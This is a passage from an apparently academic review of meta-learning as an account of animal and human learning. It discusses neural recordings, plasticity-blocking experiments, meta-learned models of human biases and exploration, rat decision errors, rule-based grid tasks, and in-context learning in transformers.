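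These recordings show a change in how animals learn from reward, which is what the outer loop should produce. But Sun and colleagues did not measure or block synaptic change. Their results are equally consistent with slow synaptic change reshaping the activity and with the activity only reflecting faster synaptic changes elsewhere.

In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) looked more closely at how such activity could carry a memory across trials. They analysed recordings of 573 to 1,023 neurons at a time from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, in two monkeys. The monkeys chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds swapped once in each block of 80 trials. A single missing reward was weak evidence of a swap, so the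 monkeys had to combine several outcomes to detect it.

The researchers found a pattern of activity, x, that tracked the probability that a swap had occurred. Its value on the next trial, k + 1, was roughly

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Rₖ,

where Rₖ was usually positive after a missing reward and negative after a reward. The activity therefore behaved like a running tally. It was steady at the start of a trial and then moved a good deal as the monkey chose and received the outcome, but higher and lower tallies stayed distinguishable throughout. A memory in activity can apparently survive the other things that an animal does between one outcome and the next choice.

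Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in 40 recurrent networks. Pushing a network's activity towards a higher tally made the network switch options sooner, and pushing it the other way delayed the switch. They did not do this in the monkeys, so the monkeys' neural activity may have reflected a tally kept elsewhere. The networks also provide little evidence about learning from reward, because the researchers trained them to copy a Bayesian model's choices.

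### Synaptic changes that the blockers could have missed

The evidence against fast learning in synapses is strongest for the kind of change that the two mouse studies blocked by targeting CaMKII. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of plasticity may contribute, such as short-lived changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. These changes could store recent outcomes in the synapse for a while and would also fade, as the expert mice's memories did, so "weights" and "activations" are much harder to separate in a brain than in a computer.

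The synaptic changes could also happen outside the amygdala. Lee and colleagues argue against this because silencing the amygdala still impaired expert mice, which it should not have done if synapses in another area had taken over the changing task. But silencing would also do harm if the amygdala passed on values that synapses in another area had stored. The neurons that tracked the current arrangement make it more plausible that the amygdala works out these values itself, although these neurons may get their information from the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex.

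Neither group blocked plasticity in the striatum, which is the most obvious place to look because the standard theory of dopamine puts trial-by-trial learning there. The dopamine experiments in the two-step task are evidence only against striatal changes that depend on dopamine. A useful next experiment would block several forms of plasticity in the striatum of mice that are already experts at reversals.

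The four studies are also hard to combine into a single account because each examined a different area. The amygdala was not part of the network in the 2018 theory, so the results there may mean that many recurrent circuits can learn to learn, and that the prefrontal cortex is less special than the theory suggested. Those results can't confirm the theory's claims about the prefrontal cortex. Of the four studies, only the experiments by Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity in an area where those claims could be tested.

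### How would a brain train such a network?

Another objection concerns the slow loop. The networks in these studies learned by backpropagation through time, the same kind of backward calculation that trained the bandit networks. The computer has to store the network's activity at every step so it can work back from an error and give each weight its own correction.

No known mechanism in the brain does this. Neurons would need a detailed record of their past activity, and error signals would have to travel backwards through that record with the right strength for every connection. Storing such a record is demanding even for a computer: to avoid running out of memory, Kim and colleagues cut the monkeys' 80-trial blocks to 24 trials for training and left excitatory neurons out of their networks. In the mouse task that Lee and colleagues used, a window of 50 trials would cover about nine minutes.

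The objection does not affect the fast loop. A network with suitable weights can learn through its activity, regardless of how it acquired those weights, and the mouse experiments test this fast learning without assuming backpropagation. Hattori and colleagues accept that the orbitofrontal cortex may use a different learning rule from the one used in their networks.

It is more serious for the claim that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex. Dopamine can signal to many synapses that an outcome was better than expected, but it doesn't by itself give each one the separate correction that backpropagation calculates. The simulations show that a prediction error can train a fast learner when a computer calculates those corrections. It is still unknown whether a rule limited to the signals available at each synapse could do the same in the few weeks the mice needed.

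## Human judgement and exploration: biases explained by past experience

Researchers have also used meta-learning to explain human choices, drawing on behaviour rather than neural recordings or experiments that block synapses. Many human judgements look irrational by the standards of probability theory. A judgement that is wrong for the problem at hand can still suit the problems a person usually meets, and can also be the best that a learner with limited capacity can manage.

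### Base rates: too little weight or too much

Suppose someone secretly picks one of two boxes, choosing the left box 10% of the time and the right box 90% of the time. In the left box 80% of the balls are red, and in the right box 20% are. The person draws a red ball. How likely is it that the ball came from the left box? By Bayes' rule, the answer is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31.

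The 10% is the prior probability, which psychologists call the base rate. Someone who ignores it will answer 0.80, and someone who ignores the ball will answer 0.10.

People sometimes give the base rate too little weight and sometimes too much. In *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), about 12% of answers to problems of this kind matched Bayes' rule, 5% ignored the base rate completely, and 25% fell between the two. The other 57% fell outside that range, so partial neglect of the base rate can't explain them. The average participant scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the base rate) to 1 (using it fully). Other experiments have found the opposite error, conservatism, in which people react too little to new evidence.

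Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) proposed a single explanation for both errors. They trained a neural network of restricted size on many probability problems. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta-learned models of cognition* that a version with just one hidden unit showed both base-rate neglect and conservatism. A network this small can't handle every problem well, so it learns to use whatever information was most useful in its past problems.

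To see why, imagine a learner that can use either the base rate or the ball, but not both. Suppose it trains on box problems in which the base rate is always close to 50% and the boxes differ as much as they do above. With a base rate of 45% and a red ball, the correct answer is 0.77. Relying on the ball gives 0.80, which adds only 0.005 bits to the expected loss (the measure used for the coin predictions). Relying on the base rate gives 0.45 and adds 0.30 bits, so the learner comes to rely on the ball. In the original problem, where the base rate is 10%, it still answers 0.80, which adds 0.82 bits. If it had trained on boxes with nearly the same contents and very uneven base rates, it would rely on the base rate and answer 0.10.

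This explanation predicts that experience changes which error people make. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes a test of this by Dasgupta and colleagues, who repeatedly gave people problems with highly informative evidence and uninformative base rates. People learned to ignore the base rates, and then made errors on test problems where the base rates were highly informative.

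The experiment is good evidence that past problems can produce this bias, because the researchers controlled what people practised on. It is weaker evidence for a limited inference network, because people might have learned to pay attention to the useful number, much as Medin thought Harlow's monkeys learned to pay attention to objects instead of positions. The practice was also brief compared with a lifetime of judging probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show where people's usual errors come from.

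### When simple rules are enough

Many everyday decisions involve comparing two options on several attributes. Suppose flat A beats flat B by 1.0 on size but falls short by 0.6 on location and 0.7 on condition, all on comparable scales. Someone who decides by size alone, which is called one-reason decision-making, will choose A. Someone who adds up the differences, which is called equal weighting, gets −0.3 and chooses B. Psychologists call such rules heuristics and have argued for decades about whether people use them.

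Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, tried to predict when people would use each rule. In their task, a person repeatedly chooses between options A and B and then learns which was better. If xᵢ is A's advantage on attribute i and wᵢ is the importance of that attribute, the probability that A is better is

P(A is better) = Φ(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ / (√2 σ)),

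where σ is the amount of noise in each option's quality and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An ideal learner estimates a separate weight for every attribute. A one-reason learner estimates one weight and ignores the other attributes, and an equal-weighting learner uses one weight for all of them.

The researchers trained a recurrent network to estimate the weights from earlier comparisons, while limiting the number of bits needed to store the network. They used supervised learning, as in the coin experiments, so the model is an example of meta-learning but not of meta-RL.

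The strategy that emerged depended on what the network could take for granted about its tasks:

| What the learner knows | Strategy that emerges |
|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most, but not whether each one helps or hurts | One-reason decision-making |
| That every attribute helps, but not which matter most | Equal weighting |
| Neither | A weighted combination |

If every attribute helps and none is known to matter more, adding them up is a sensible first guess that requires no learning about individual attributes. If the learner knows which attribute matters most, it can get much of the benefit by learning only whether that attribute helps or hurts.

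In three experiments, Binz and colleagues report that the vast majority of people used a heuristic when the model predicted they would. Without the extra information, people combined the attributes with different weights. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Most of the evidence for one-reason decisions came from experiments in which people had to spend money, time or effort to get information, and there was little when information was free. In the new experiments information was free, and people still used simple rules if they knew enough about the attributes. Newell and colleagues had earlier found that people also switched to equal weighting when told the direction of each attribute's effect. That finding is useful support because the study wasn't designed to test this model.

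### Exploration with a limited algorithm

The networks in the next two studies did learn from reward. Both studies reanalyse an experiment in which 44 people each played 20 two-armed bandit games of ten pulls each. People don't play bandits optimally, and they differ in how they explore.

The analysis starts from an ideal learner's beliefs about the arms. Let V be the difference between their estimated values, RU the difference between the uncertainties of those estimates, and TU the total uncertainty. The probability of choosing the first arm is then

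P(first arm) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU).

The three weights show which strategy a player uses. A large w₁ means the player mostly follows estimated value, with some random variation. A large w₂ means the player seeks out the less certain arm, as UCB does. A large w₃ means choices become more random when total uncertainty is high, as in Thompson sampling. Suppose the estimates are 5 and 3, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Then V = 2 and TU = √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1, and Thompson sampling chooses the first arm 69% of the time. If both standard deviations were 1, it would choose the first arm 92% of the time.

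In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained recurrent networks on these bandits with a penalty for complicated weights. Strongly penalised networks mostly followed estimated value, while lightly penalised ones explored in more sophisticated ways. For 42 of the 44 people, there was strong evidence that this family of networks described their choices better than a rule based on value alone. The penalty that matched people's choices varied from person to person.

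Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the penalty with an explicit limit. They trained an RL² network to solve

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], subject to KL[q(W) ‖ p(W)] ≤ C,

where H is the number of pulls. Each of the network's weights W has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distribution p(W) is fixed before training, and q(W) is the result of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them measures the information needed to store the trained weights, known as the description length. A network with a small C can implement only a simple learning algorithm.

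With fewer than about 140 bits, the networks chose by value, but very noisily. Above that, they behaved more and more like Thompson sampling, and above about 1,400 bits they also sought out the uncertain arm a little. The researchers compared this family with the three-weight formula using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accurate predictions and penalises extra fitted parameters. Lower scores are better, and random guessing would score about 12,200. The networks scored 5,563 and the formula 6,159. The networks also described 32 of the 44 people best. The formula needs three fitted weights per person, so the penalty may explain part of the gap.

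Binz and Schulz then tested whether changing the limit would reproduce known differences between people. In the Iowa Gambling Task, two arms always pay 100 points but carry occasional penalties that average 125 per pull, so they lose an average of 25 points per pull. The other two pay 50 with penalties averaging 25, so they gain an average of 25. Healthy people learn to prefer the second pair. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes, keep choosing the losing arms and do worse than chance. Networks with a small description length did the same. The constant gain is easier to learn than the irregular penalty, so a very limited learner mostly learns about the gain.

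The other comparison involved 147 people aged 12 to 28. Older participants were more likely to try the less familiar arm when they had several choices left to benefit from what they learned, but random exploration did not change with age in this way. Increasing the networks' description length reproduced both results, although its effect on trying the less familiar arm was only about half as large as the effect of age.

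Nobody has measured the description length of a person's exploration strategy, so the comparisons with brain damage and age rest on analogy. Binz and Endres also point out that changing their penalty is mathematically equivalent to changing how much data the network is assumed to have learned from. A person who matches a heavily penalised network could therefore have limited capacity or little experience of similar problems, and only the second explanation traces the bias to the person's past.

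### What meta-learning offers that a Bayesian model doesn't

These studies belong to a research programme that Binz and colleagues, who include Botvinick and Jane Wang, set out in their 2024 article. The programme builds on rational analysis, in which researchers specify a goal and an environment, work out the best possible behaviour, usually using Bayes' rule, and compare people with it. Since meta-learning can approximate the same answers, a meta-learned model should also be able to capture any behaviour that a Bayesian model captures, but that alone is no reason to switch from Bayesian models to meta-learned ones.

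Their running example is a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm. Suppose the average lengths of species follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. The best prediction for the next insect is then a weighted average of the general mean and the mean of the sample:

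(10/3² + 3 × 14.33/2²) / (1/3² + 3/2²) = 13.8 cm.

Most realistic assumptions don't lead to such a simple formula. A meta-learned network can still approximate the answer through amortised inference, which does most of the computation during training. But Binz and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can too, so only experiments can show which method describes people best.

A more distinctive advantage of meta-learning is that it needs only samples, whereas a Bayesian model needs an explicit prior and an explicit account of how the data arise. An insect's length, for example, also depends on its age, its genes and the climate, and no biologist could express all of that as a probability formula. But a researcher with a large database of measured insects could train a network directly on the data.

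The same problem occurs in psychology. When Lucas and colleagues (2015) modelled how people learn the relationship between two quantities, they had to guess which relationships people expect. They assumed that people expect 98.8% to be linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% some other curve. This worked well, but nobody knew whether relationships in the world occur in those proportions.

The other two advantages are that researchers can make a model more realistic by limiting the network's size or description length, as in the studies above, and by designing the network to reflect what they know about the brain. A Bayesian model could include such limits in principle, but Binz and colleagues say nobody has found one that reproduces all the findings on base rates and heuristics.

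The programme mostly uses meta-learning to build good learners, and sets aside the question of how people come to learn well. Binz and colleagues are interested in the fully trained network, and doubt that people learn to learn through the kind of training used for networks. A trained network's good fit to human choices supports the idea that people's assumptions suit their environment, but it is weak evidence that slow changes in synapses produced those assumptions, since evolution, schooling or explicit reasoning could also have done so.

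### Can the right training tasks explain anything?

A serious objection is that this kind of explanation may be too flexible. Jones and Love (2011) criticised rational Bayesian models as "significantly unconstrained". A researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In meta-learning, the researcher chooses the training tasks, the network's design and its capacity limit instead of a prior.

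The study of adolescents shows how this can happen. The effect in the networks was too small, so Binz and Schulz suggested that people might expect noisier rewards than the experiment provided. They retrained the networks with 50% more noise, and the effect grew, but there was no independent evidence that people expect this much noise. The effect was still too small after the change, so the model can't fit every result. The objection applies less to the original bandit comparison, because the networks trained on the same distribution of bandits that people played.

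Binz and colleagues answer critics of rational models by pointing out that meta-learning makes it easy to add limits and biological detail. This helps only if the limits come from independent evidence, since otherwise each one is another thing to adjust to fit the data. A more convincing answer is to control people's experience, as in the base-rate experiment, and predict how their errors will change.

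Another objection is that a trained network explains little, because it replaces one system we don't understand, the mind, with another. Binz and colleagues call this perhaps the greatest drawback of their approach. Some Bayesian models give a formula from which researchers can derive new predictions, but a network doesn't. Binz and colleagues suggest running psychological experiments on networks and designing networks that are easier to interpret. The heuristics model, for example, outputs a weight for each attribute, so researchers can see which strategy it is using.

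I think this objection is only partly right. The heuristics study explains when people should use each rule by comparing networks trained in different environments, and that explanation doesn't depend on understanding every connection in those networks. But it doesn't explain how people carry out the rule.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. If a network behaves differently from people, the theory may be wrong or the network may be badly trained. Complex tasks often have no exact answer to check the network against.

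### Taking the training tasks from a language model

Researchers have less freedom to choose the training tasks if the tasks come from another source. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, used a language model to generate problems in which a learner must sort items into categories. They trained a network on these problems and called the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI. It explained people's choices better than seven other models in two experiments. It also performed very well on a standard collection of real classification problems, which suggests that its assumptions were useful outside psychology.

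Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, extended the method to 15 experiments. To study how people learn relationships between quantities, they asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to give 20 plausible pairs of values for each. This produced about 10,000 tasks. They trained a transformer on these tasks to predict each value from the earlier examples, again using correct answers rather than rewards.

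About 75% of the invented relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear ones sloped upwards and passed close to zero. The researchers compared the tasks with 60 real datasets and concluded that the mix was realistic. This mix is much more varied than the one Lucas and colleagues had assumed.

ERMI shared several human tendencies. It learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and had more trouble with periodic relationships. In an earlier experiment, 14 people learned the line y = 2.2x + 30 from examples in the middle of its range. When asked about smaller values of x, they guessed too low, as if the line passed closer to zero than it did. ERMI made the same mistake. In another experiment, 177 people drew the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points. Beyond the range of the points, ERMI's average squared error in predicting the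 drawings was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a network trained on the hand-written prior.

The results for category learning were less clear. In one dataset, ERMI was the best model for an estimated 43% of people, and an older Bayesian model for 41%. In another experiment, people first compared items with a typical member of each category and later with individual examples they remembered. ERMI also came to rely on individual examples, but it didn't start with a clear preference for typical members. Jagadish and colleagues conclude that adaptation to realistic tasks is enough to explain much of human cognition. That goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from 15 experiments on three kinds of laboratory task.

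For decision-making, they trained separate networks on tasks with ranked attributes, tasks with helpful attributes and tasks with neither guarantee. The networks' weights were most uneven when attributes were ranked and most equal when they were helpful, as the earlier heuristics study had found. But ERMI has no explicit limit on its description length, so knowledge of the environment may explain much of the difference between strategies in that study without any shortage of resources.

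The networks also didn't follow a pure one-reason rule, which would put all the weight on one of the four attributes. Such a rule would score 0.75 on a measure of how unevenly the weight is spread, but the first group averaged only 0.34, about the score for weights of 9, 4, 2 and 2. A limit on resources might still be needed to get from weighting one attribute heavily to ignoring the rest.

The language model's training text came largely from people, so the tasks it generated may reflect what people believe about the world as well as what the world is like. If so, it would be less surprising that a network trained on those tasks shares human biases. The prompts also began by describing the user as a psychologist planning a function learning experiment. Claude 2 may therefore have reproduced the kinds of relationships that psychologists like to use, many of which are simple rising lines.

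The comparisons with real datasets reduce this concern for relationships and categories. For decision-making, the researchers compared the generated tasks only with other generated tasks, so it is less certain that those tasks are realistic. Still, a prior that comes from a fixed procedure and can be checked against real data is clearly better than one chosen by hand.

### Learning to learn and the way people see

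These models all explain how people use information. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) asked whether learning to learn also shapes how people represent what they see. Their question relates to the 2019 review's claim that slow learning determines which situations a learner treats as similar.

The researchers used four existing image-recognition networks with fixed weights. To create tasks, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as small animals or things made of fabric. This gave 7,251 training tasks. In each task, a transformer received a sequence of 120 images and had to predict which images had the hidden feature. It received the correct answer after each prediction, so this was also supervised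 learning.

Before the images reached the transformer, a trainable layer reweighted and recombined their features. The researchers tested whether this layer made the images' representations more like people's. In one dataset, over 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices about which of three pictures was the odd one out. The new representations predicted these choices better than the original representations did for all four networks. They also better predicted how people learned to sort images into categories. When people learned which images gave more reward, the new representations were clearly better for two networks and made no meaningful difference for the other two.

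The most useful comparison was between the meta-learning network and one trained on the same tasks without having to learn them on the spot. The second network had a separate output for each task, so it never had to work out which task it was facing. The meta-learned representations matched human behaviour better in most comparisons. They also better predicted activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes, although the scans came from only three people. The comparison is a stronger test of meta-learning than a good fit alone, because both networks were trained on the same tasks and only one had to learn how to learn them.

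Training on textures and parts of objects, or on features that mixed several concepts, usually produced representations that matched human behaviour less well. The choice of tasks made no consistent difference to how well the representations matched brain activity.

The tasks came from CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with captions, so human descriptions had already shaped the available concepts even though the researchers didn't train on human similarity judgements or brain data. The tests used only the layer that transforms the images, and a simple statistical learner, rather than the transformer, then simulated how people learned the new categories and rewards. The study therefore provides evidence about how slow learning changes representations, but doesn't test whether people's fast learning works like the transformer's.

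## When the test does not match past experience: rats' errors and patterned grids

If past tasks shape how a learner learns, it should make predictable mistakes on a task unlike them by applying its old assumptions. The network trained on arms whose reward probabilities summed to one did this when it faced independent arms.

Researchers can test this account by starting from an animal's odd mistake and training networks to see what kind of past experience produces it. If that experience is plausible for the animal, the account gains support. They can also train a network on tasks that ought to produce a human bias. If the bias doesn't appear, the tasks alone can't explain it.

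### Rats that ignore what they know after an error

Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), in *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, trained rats to listen to a mixture of a high and a low tone and poke the left or right port, depending on which tone was louder. A correct choice gave water, and a wrong one led to a bright light and a five-second wait. The correct side stayed the same as on the previous trial 70% of the time in "repeating" blocks of 200 trials, and 20% of the time in "alternating" blocks. Nothing signalled the type of block, so the rats had to infer it from recent trials.

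To measure whether they did, the researchers fitted the formula

P(repeat the last choice) = Φ(βe + b),

where e is how strongly the sound favours repeating, β is the rat's sensitivity to the sound, and Φ again turns the total into a probability. The number b is the repeating bias. If b is 0.5 and the tones are equally loud (e = 0), the rat repeats its last choice 69% of the time.

After correct choices, all ten rats tended to repeat their last choice in repeating blocks and to switch in alternating ones. This bias grew with each correct repetition or alternation until it levelled off after five to ten. But a single error reduced the bias almost to zero, however long the run before the error. Accuracy was 76% after a correct choice and 72% after an error.

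The rats were wasting useful information. If a rat in a repeating block pokes left and gets no water, the right port must have been correct, because there are only two. The right port will be correct again with a probability of 0.7, so an ideal observer would favour it as strongly as after choosing it and being rewarded.

The rats' old bias returned as soon as they made another correct choice, so they hadn't forgotten the pattern. Shortening the wait after errors made no difference. Rats that had met only random sequences showed a weaker version of the same behaviour, so the blocks can't have created it.

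### A world with more than two options

Ignoring the pattern after an error makes more sense in a world with many options, where an error rules out one option without revealing the right one. Suppose there are eight ports, and the correct port stays the same with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise moves to one of the other seven at random. After a reward, the animal knows which port has the 0.7 chance. After an error, and leaving aside what it heard, each of the seven ports it didn't choose had a 1/7 chance of being the correct one. The chance that any one of them is correct next is therefore

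(1/7 × 0.7) + (6/7 × 0.3/7) = 0.14,

which is barely above the 0.125 of a blind guess. A learner used to such a world loses almost nothing by setting its expectation aside for one trial.

This also explains why the bias comes back. The animal still has good evidence that the correct port tends to repeat, but after an error it doesn't know which port would repeat. Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their rats.

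The group later tested the idea on recurrent networks. Networks trained only on the two-choice task learned to use the pattern after errors as well as after correct choices, and outperformed the rats. Networks first trained on a task with more than two choices ignored the pattern after errors, much as the rats did. In a commentary on this work, Katzner and Busse (2023) take it as evidence that innate knowledge and earlier experience both help and constrain animals.

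The group had explained the rats' behavior differently after an earlier experiment, concluding that rats settle for an easier, second-best strategy because of some limit on their capacity or time. In *RNNs develop history biases in an expectation-guided two-alternative forced choice task* (2019), Molano-Mazon, Yang and colleagues trained 217 networks of 16 units on the two-choice task alone. All of them went through an early stage in which they behaved like the rats, and about half never got past it. The rest learned to reverse their bias after an error, which improved their performance. Networks were more likely to stay at the early stage if they were small, had little training or received no information about the last reward.

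The two experiments are compatible, since larger networks escaped the early stage more often. But together they show that either a richer past or limited resources can produce the error, so reproducing it doesn't establish which one causes it in rats. Researchers could test this by giving young rats long practice on varied tasks in which every error reveals the right answer. The habit should weaken if it comes from a rat's own experience; if it persists, evolution or limited capacity would be a better explanation.

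The ten rats completed an average of about 56,000 trials each, and all of them still dropped their bias after errors. Slow learning did strengthen the bias after correct choices when rats used to random sequences began to meet the blocks, but it apparently didn't change the response to errors. Botvinick and colleagues' cascade can accommodate this by attributing the habit to evolution, but the researchers already knew which error they wanted to explain when they chose the many-option task. Measuring how often rats face more than two options in the wild, and how informative their errors are, would make the explanation less flexible.

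Controlling past experience directly also helps. Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, train networks on simple tasks first, because animals never begin an experiment without prior experience. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* applies the idea to mice. The researchers gave the mice a different preparatory task from the usual one, because networks trained on it first had developed a different strategy on the main task, which involved timing odours. They conclude that preparatory training is critical to the abstractions that animals form.

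### Grids with and without a rule

The experiments with rats start with an error and look for its cause in the rats' past experience. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) instead chose the experience first. They trained a meta-RL agent on tasks that follow simple rules and asked whether it acquired a human-like preference for rules.

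The player sees a 7 × 7 grid with one red tile showing. Clicking any other tile reveals it as red or blue, and the player tries to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. On the rule-based boards, the red tiles form a chain, a tree or a loop, which the researchers built by applying one simple rule repeatedly. A player who recognises a chain can keep following the line.

The control boards had similar statistics but no such rule behind them. To make them, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each tile of a rule-based board from all the others. They then started with a random grid and used the network's probabilities to redraw one tile at a time, going through the whole grid 20 times. The two sets of boards did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue or in how often neighbouring tiles matched, in pairs or in threes.

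The agent was an LSTM network similar to the one in the bandit experiments. The researchers trained separate copies on the two kinds of board for a million episodes each and tested them on new boards. Fifty people, half on each kind of board, played 24 boards without any training.

People uncovered fewer blue tiles on rule-based boards than on control boards, while the agents did better on control boards. People also chose red tiles more often in the second half of a rule-based board, as we would expect if they first worked out the shape and then followed it. The agents improved in this way only on control boards, where people did not.

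People did better than these agents on both kinds of board, so the agents might have been poor players in general. To check, the researchers added a convolutional layer, which helps a network detect relationships between nearby tiles. The new agent beat people on the control boards but still lost to them on the rule-based ones, so it could learn well but was biased toward different patterns than people were.

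### Is the comparison fair?

The control boards may favour networks, because a network generated them. Unlike with coins and bandits, we also don't know how well an ideal player would do on either kind of board. The agents may have done worse on rule-based boards partly because those boards are harder. That can't explain why people did better on them, but it makes it hard to tell how far the agents fell short of what their training tasks allowed.

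Later experiments by the group answer some of these doubts. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison with 800 people and eight rules, including symmetry, rectangles and copies of a shape. Overall, people again did better with rules and agents did better without them. Three other kinds of network, including a transformer and a recurrent network with episodic memory, showed the same overall pattern as the original agent.

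The researchers also looked at individual choices on half-finished boards. On a symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people clicked one that had to be red.

The exceptions were that the recurrent agent did better with the rule than without it for rectangles and crosses, and that people did no better on symmetrical boards than on their controls. Recurrent training can therefore produce a preference for some simple shapes. The results don't support a general claim that people use rules and networks use statistics. That distinction is partly a matter of degree, because a rule is also a regularity in the tiles, and people and networks differ in which regularities they find easily.

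In another experiment, described in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) had people create the boards. Each person saw a 4 × 4 grid with one tile hidden and chose its colour so that a very simple rule could have produced the whole board. The next person received the result with a different tile hidden. After many steps, the boards reflected what people expect simple patterns to look like. An agent trained only on these boards did better on machine-made control boards it had never practised on. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the same agent played both kinds of board.

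### What the training tasks don't supply

These results count against a simple version of the account, in which a learner's assumptions come entirely from its tasks. The agents had at least a million episodes of suitable experience, but their assumptions still differed from those of people, who had no practice. Kumar and colleagues say that the outer loop has a "meta-inductive bias", meaning that the network's design and training method make some regularities easier to acquire than others.

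This doesn't contradict the argument that the best possible learner is Bayesian, because training can stop short of the optimum, as it did for RL² on 50-armed bandits. When it does, the network's own inductive biases help determine which regularities it has learned.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) makes a related point about a different method, MAML, which learns starting weights and then adjusts them for each new task. Mathematically, those weights act as a prior, but this prior is whatever starting point suits the particular network, and it needn't resemble the actual distribution of tasks.

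Kumar and colleagues leave open the possibility that meta-learning could produce a preference for rules. They suggest that networks designed to break their input into parts might acquire it more easily, and that a much richer training environment might be enough even for simple networks. The second suggestion is harder to test, because no one can reproduce everything a person has experienced by adulthood.

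In their 2022 work with human-made boards, they tried a more direct remedy by training the agent to predict a numerical summary of how people had described each board in words while it learned the game. This improved its performance on the human-made boards and made it worse on the control boards, so its pattern of success became more like people's. Descriptions that only listed the position of every red tile worked less well. Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that language can be a source of human abstractions.

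The remedy helps with building human-like agents, but it explains less about people, because the descriptions already contain the human abstractions that the agent lacked. A more informative version replaced the human descriptions with a program that writes short instructions for drawing each board and saves useful sequences of steps for reuse. Training the agent to predict the program's representations also made it more human-like, and more so when the program could save and reuse steps. A pressure to find short descriptions may therefore produce some of the same preferences as human language. However, the program worked from boards that people had made, so human preferences entered at that stage.

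### Symbols or pictures

A model can also fail to make human errors because its input is unlike what people see. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained networks to remember objects and judge whether two of them matched in category, identity or position. Some networks received images that an existing image-recognition network had processed. Others received codes for each object's category, identity, position, angle and size. All learned from correct answers instead of rewards.

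Twenty people did each of 12 tasks. To see whether models and people found the same trials difficult, the researchers correlated each model's chance of being right on a trial with people's. Across five network designs, the correlation was on average 0.199 higher for networks that used images than for those that used codes. The networks that used codes were more accurate after full training, so the researchers compared them at an earlier stage, when their accuracy was similar to that of the networks that used images. The best model reached only 64% of the consistency that groups of people had with each other.

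To find the source of the difference, they took recurrent weights trained on codes, froze them, and trained new input and output connections for images. The correlation with people was 0.446, almost the same as the 0.452 for networks trained on images throughout. With random recurrent weights it was 0.274. When the network received codes, weights trained on images raised the correlation only slightly (0.138, compared with 0.126 for random weights). The more human-like errors depended mainly on the input. This makes sense because the codes for any two identities differ by the same amount, so nothing in them would lead a network to confuse two objects that look alike.

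The study doesn't test fast learning, because the input specified which task the networks were doing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't separate the effect of images from the effect of the image-recognition network's earlier training. That training is a kind of slow learning, and it determines which objects look similar, so the result fits the 2019 review's account of similarity quite well.

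It also suggests that the grid experiments did not compare agents and people on equal terms. The agents received the tiles as codes and had to learn about shapes from the game alone, whereas people had years of experience with lines, loops and symmetrical objects. The convolutional layer helped the agent relate neighbouring tiles but gave it none of that experience. A fairer test would measure whether an agent still did better on the boards without a rule if it saw them as pictures and its visual system had already been trained on natural images.

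## Transformers and language models: learning within the context

Most of the networks described so far carried what they learned about a task in a hidden state. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, instead rereads the task's history from its input. In in-context learning, a sequence model improves at a task by using the material in its input (its context), while its weights stay the same. When that material is a record of actions and the rewards that followed, researchers call the process in-context reinforcement learning.

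### Rereading the history

A transformer reads its context through attention. It turns each stored step i into a key kᵢ, which serves as a label, and contents vᵢ. It turns the current step into a query q. All three are lists of numbers, and the output is

Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where q·kᵢ measures how well the query matches the key and d is the length of the lists. If two stored steps have scores (q·kᵢ/√d) of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%.

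This is the same kind of weighted average that episodic reinforcement learning uses to estimate values, except that training determines the similarity measure and how the network uses the result. A transformer trained on many related tasks therefore combines the 2019 review's two remedies for slow learning, by storing individual events and learning assumptions about its tasks. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer of this kind that often went straight to a reward after finding it once, and discovered shortcuts. It did better than standard value-learning agents trained on the same experience, and the researchers attribute this to what it had learned from earlier tasks.

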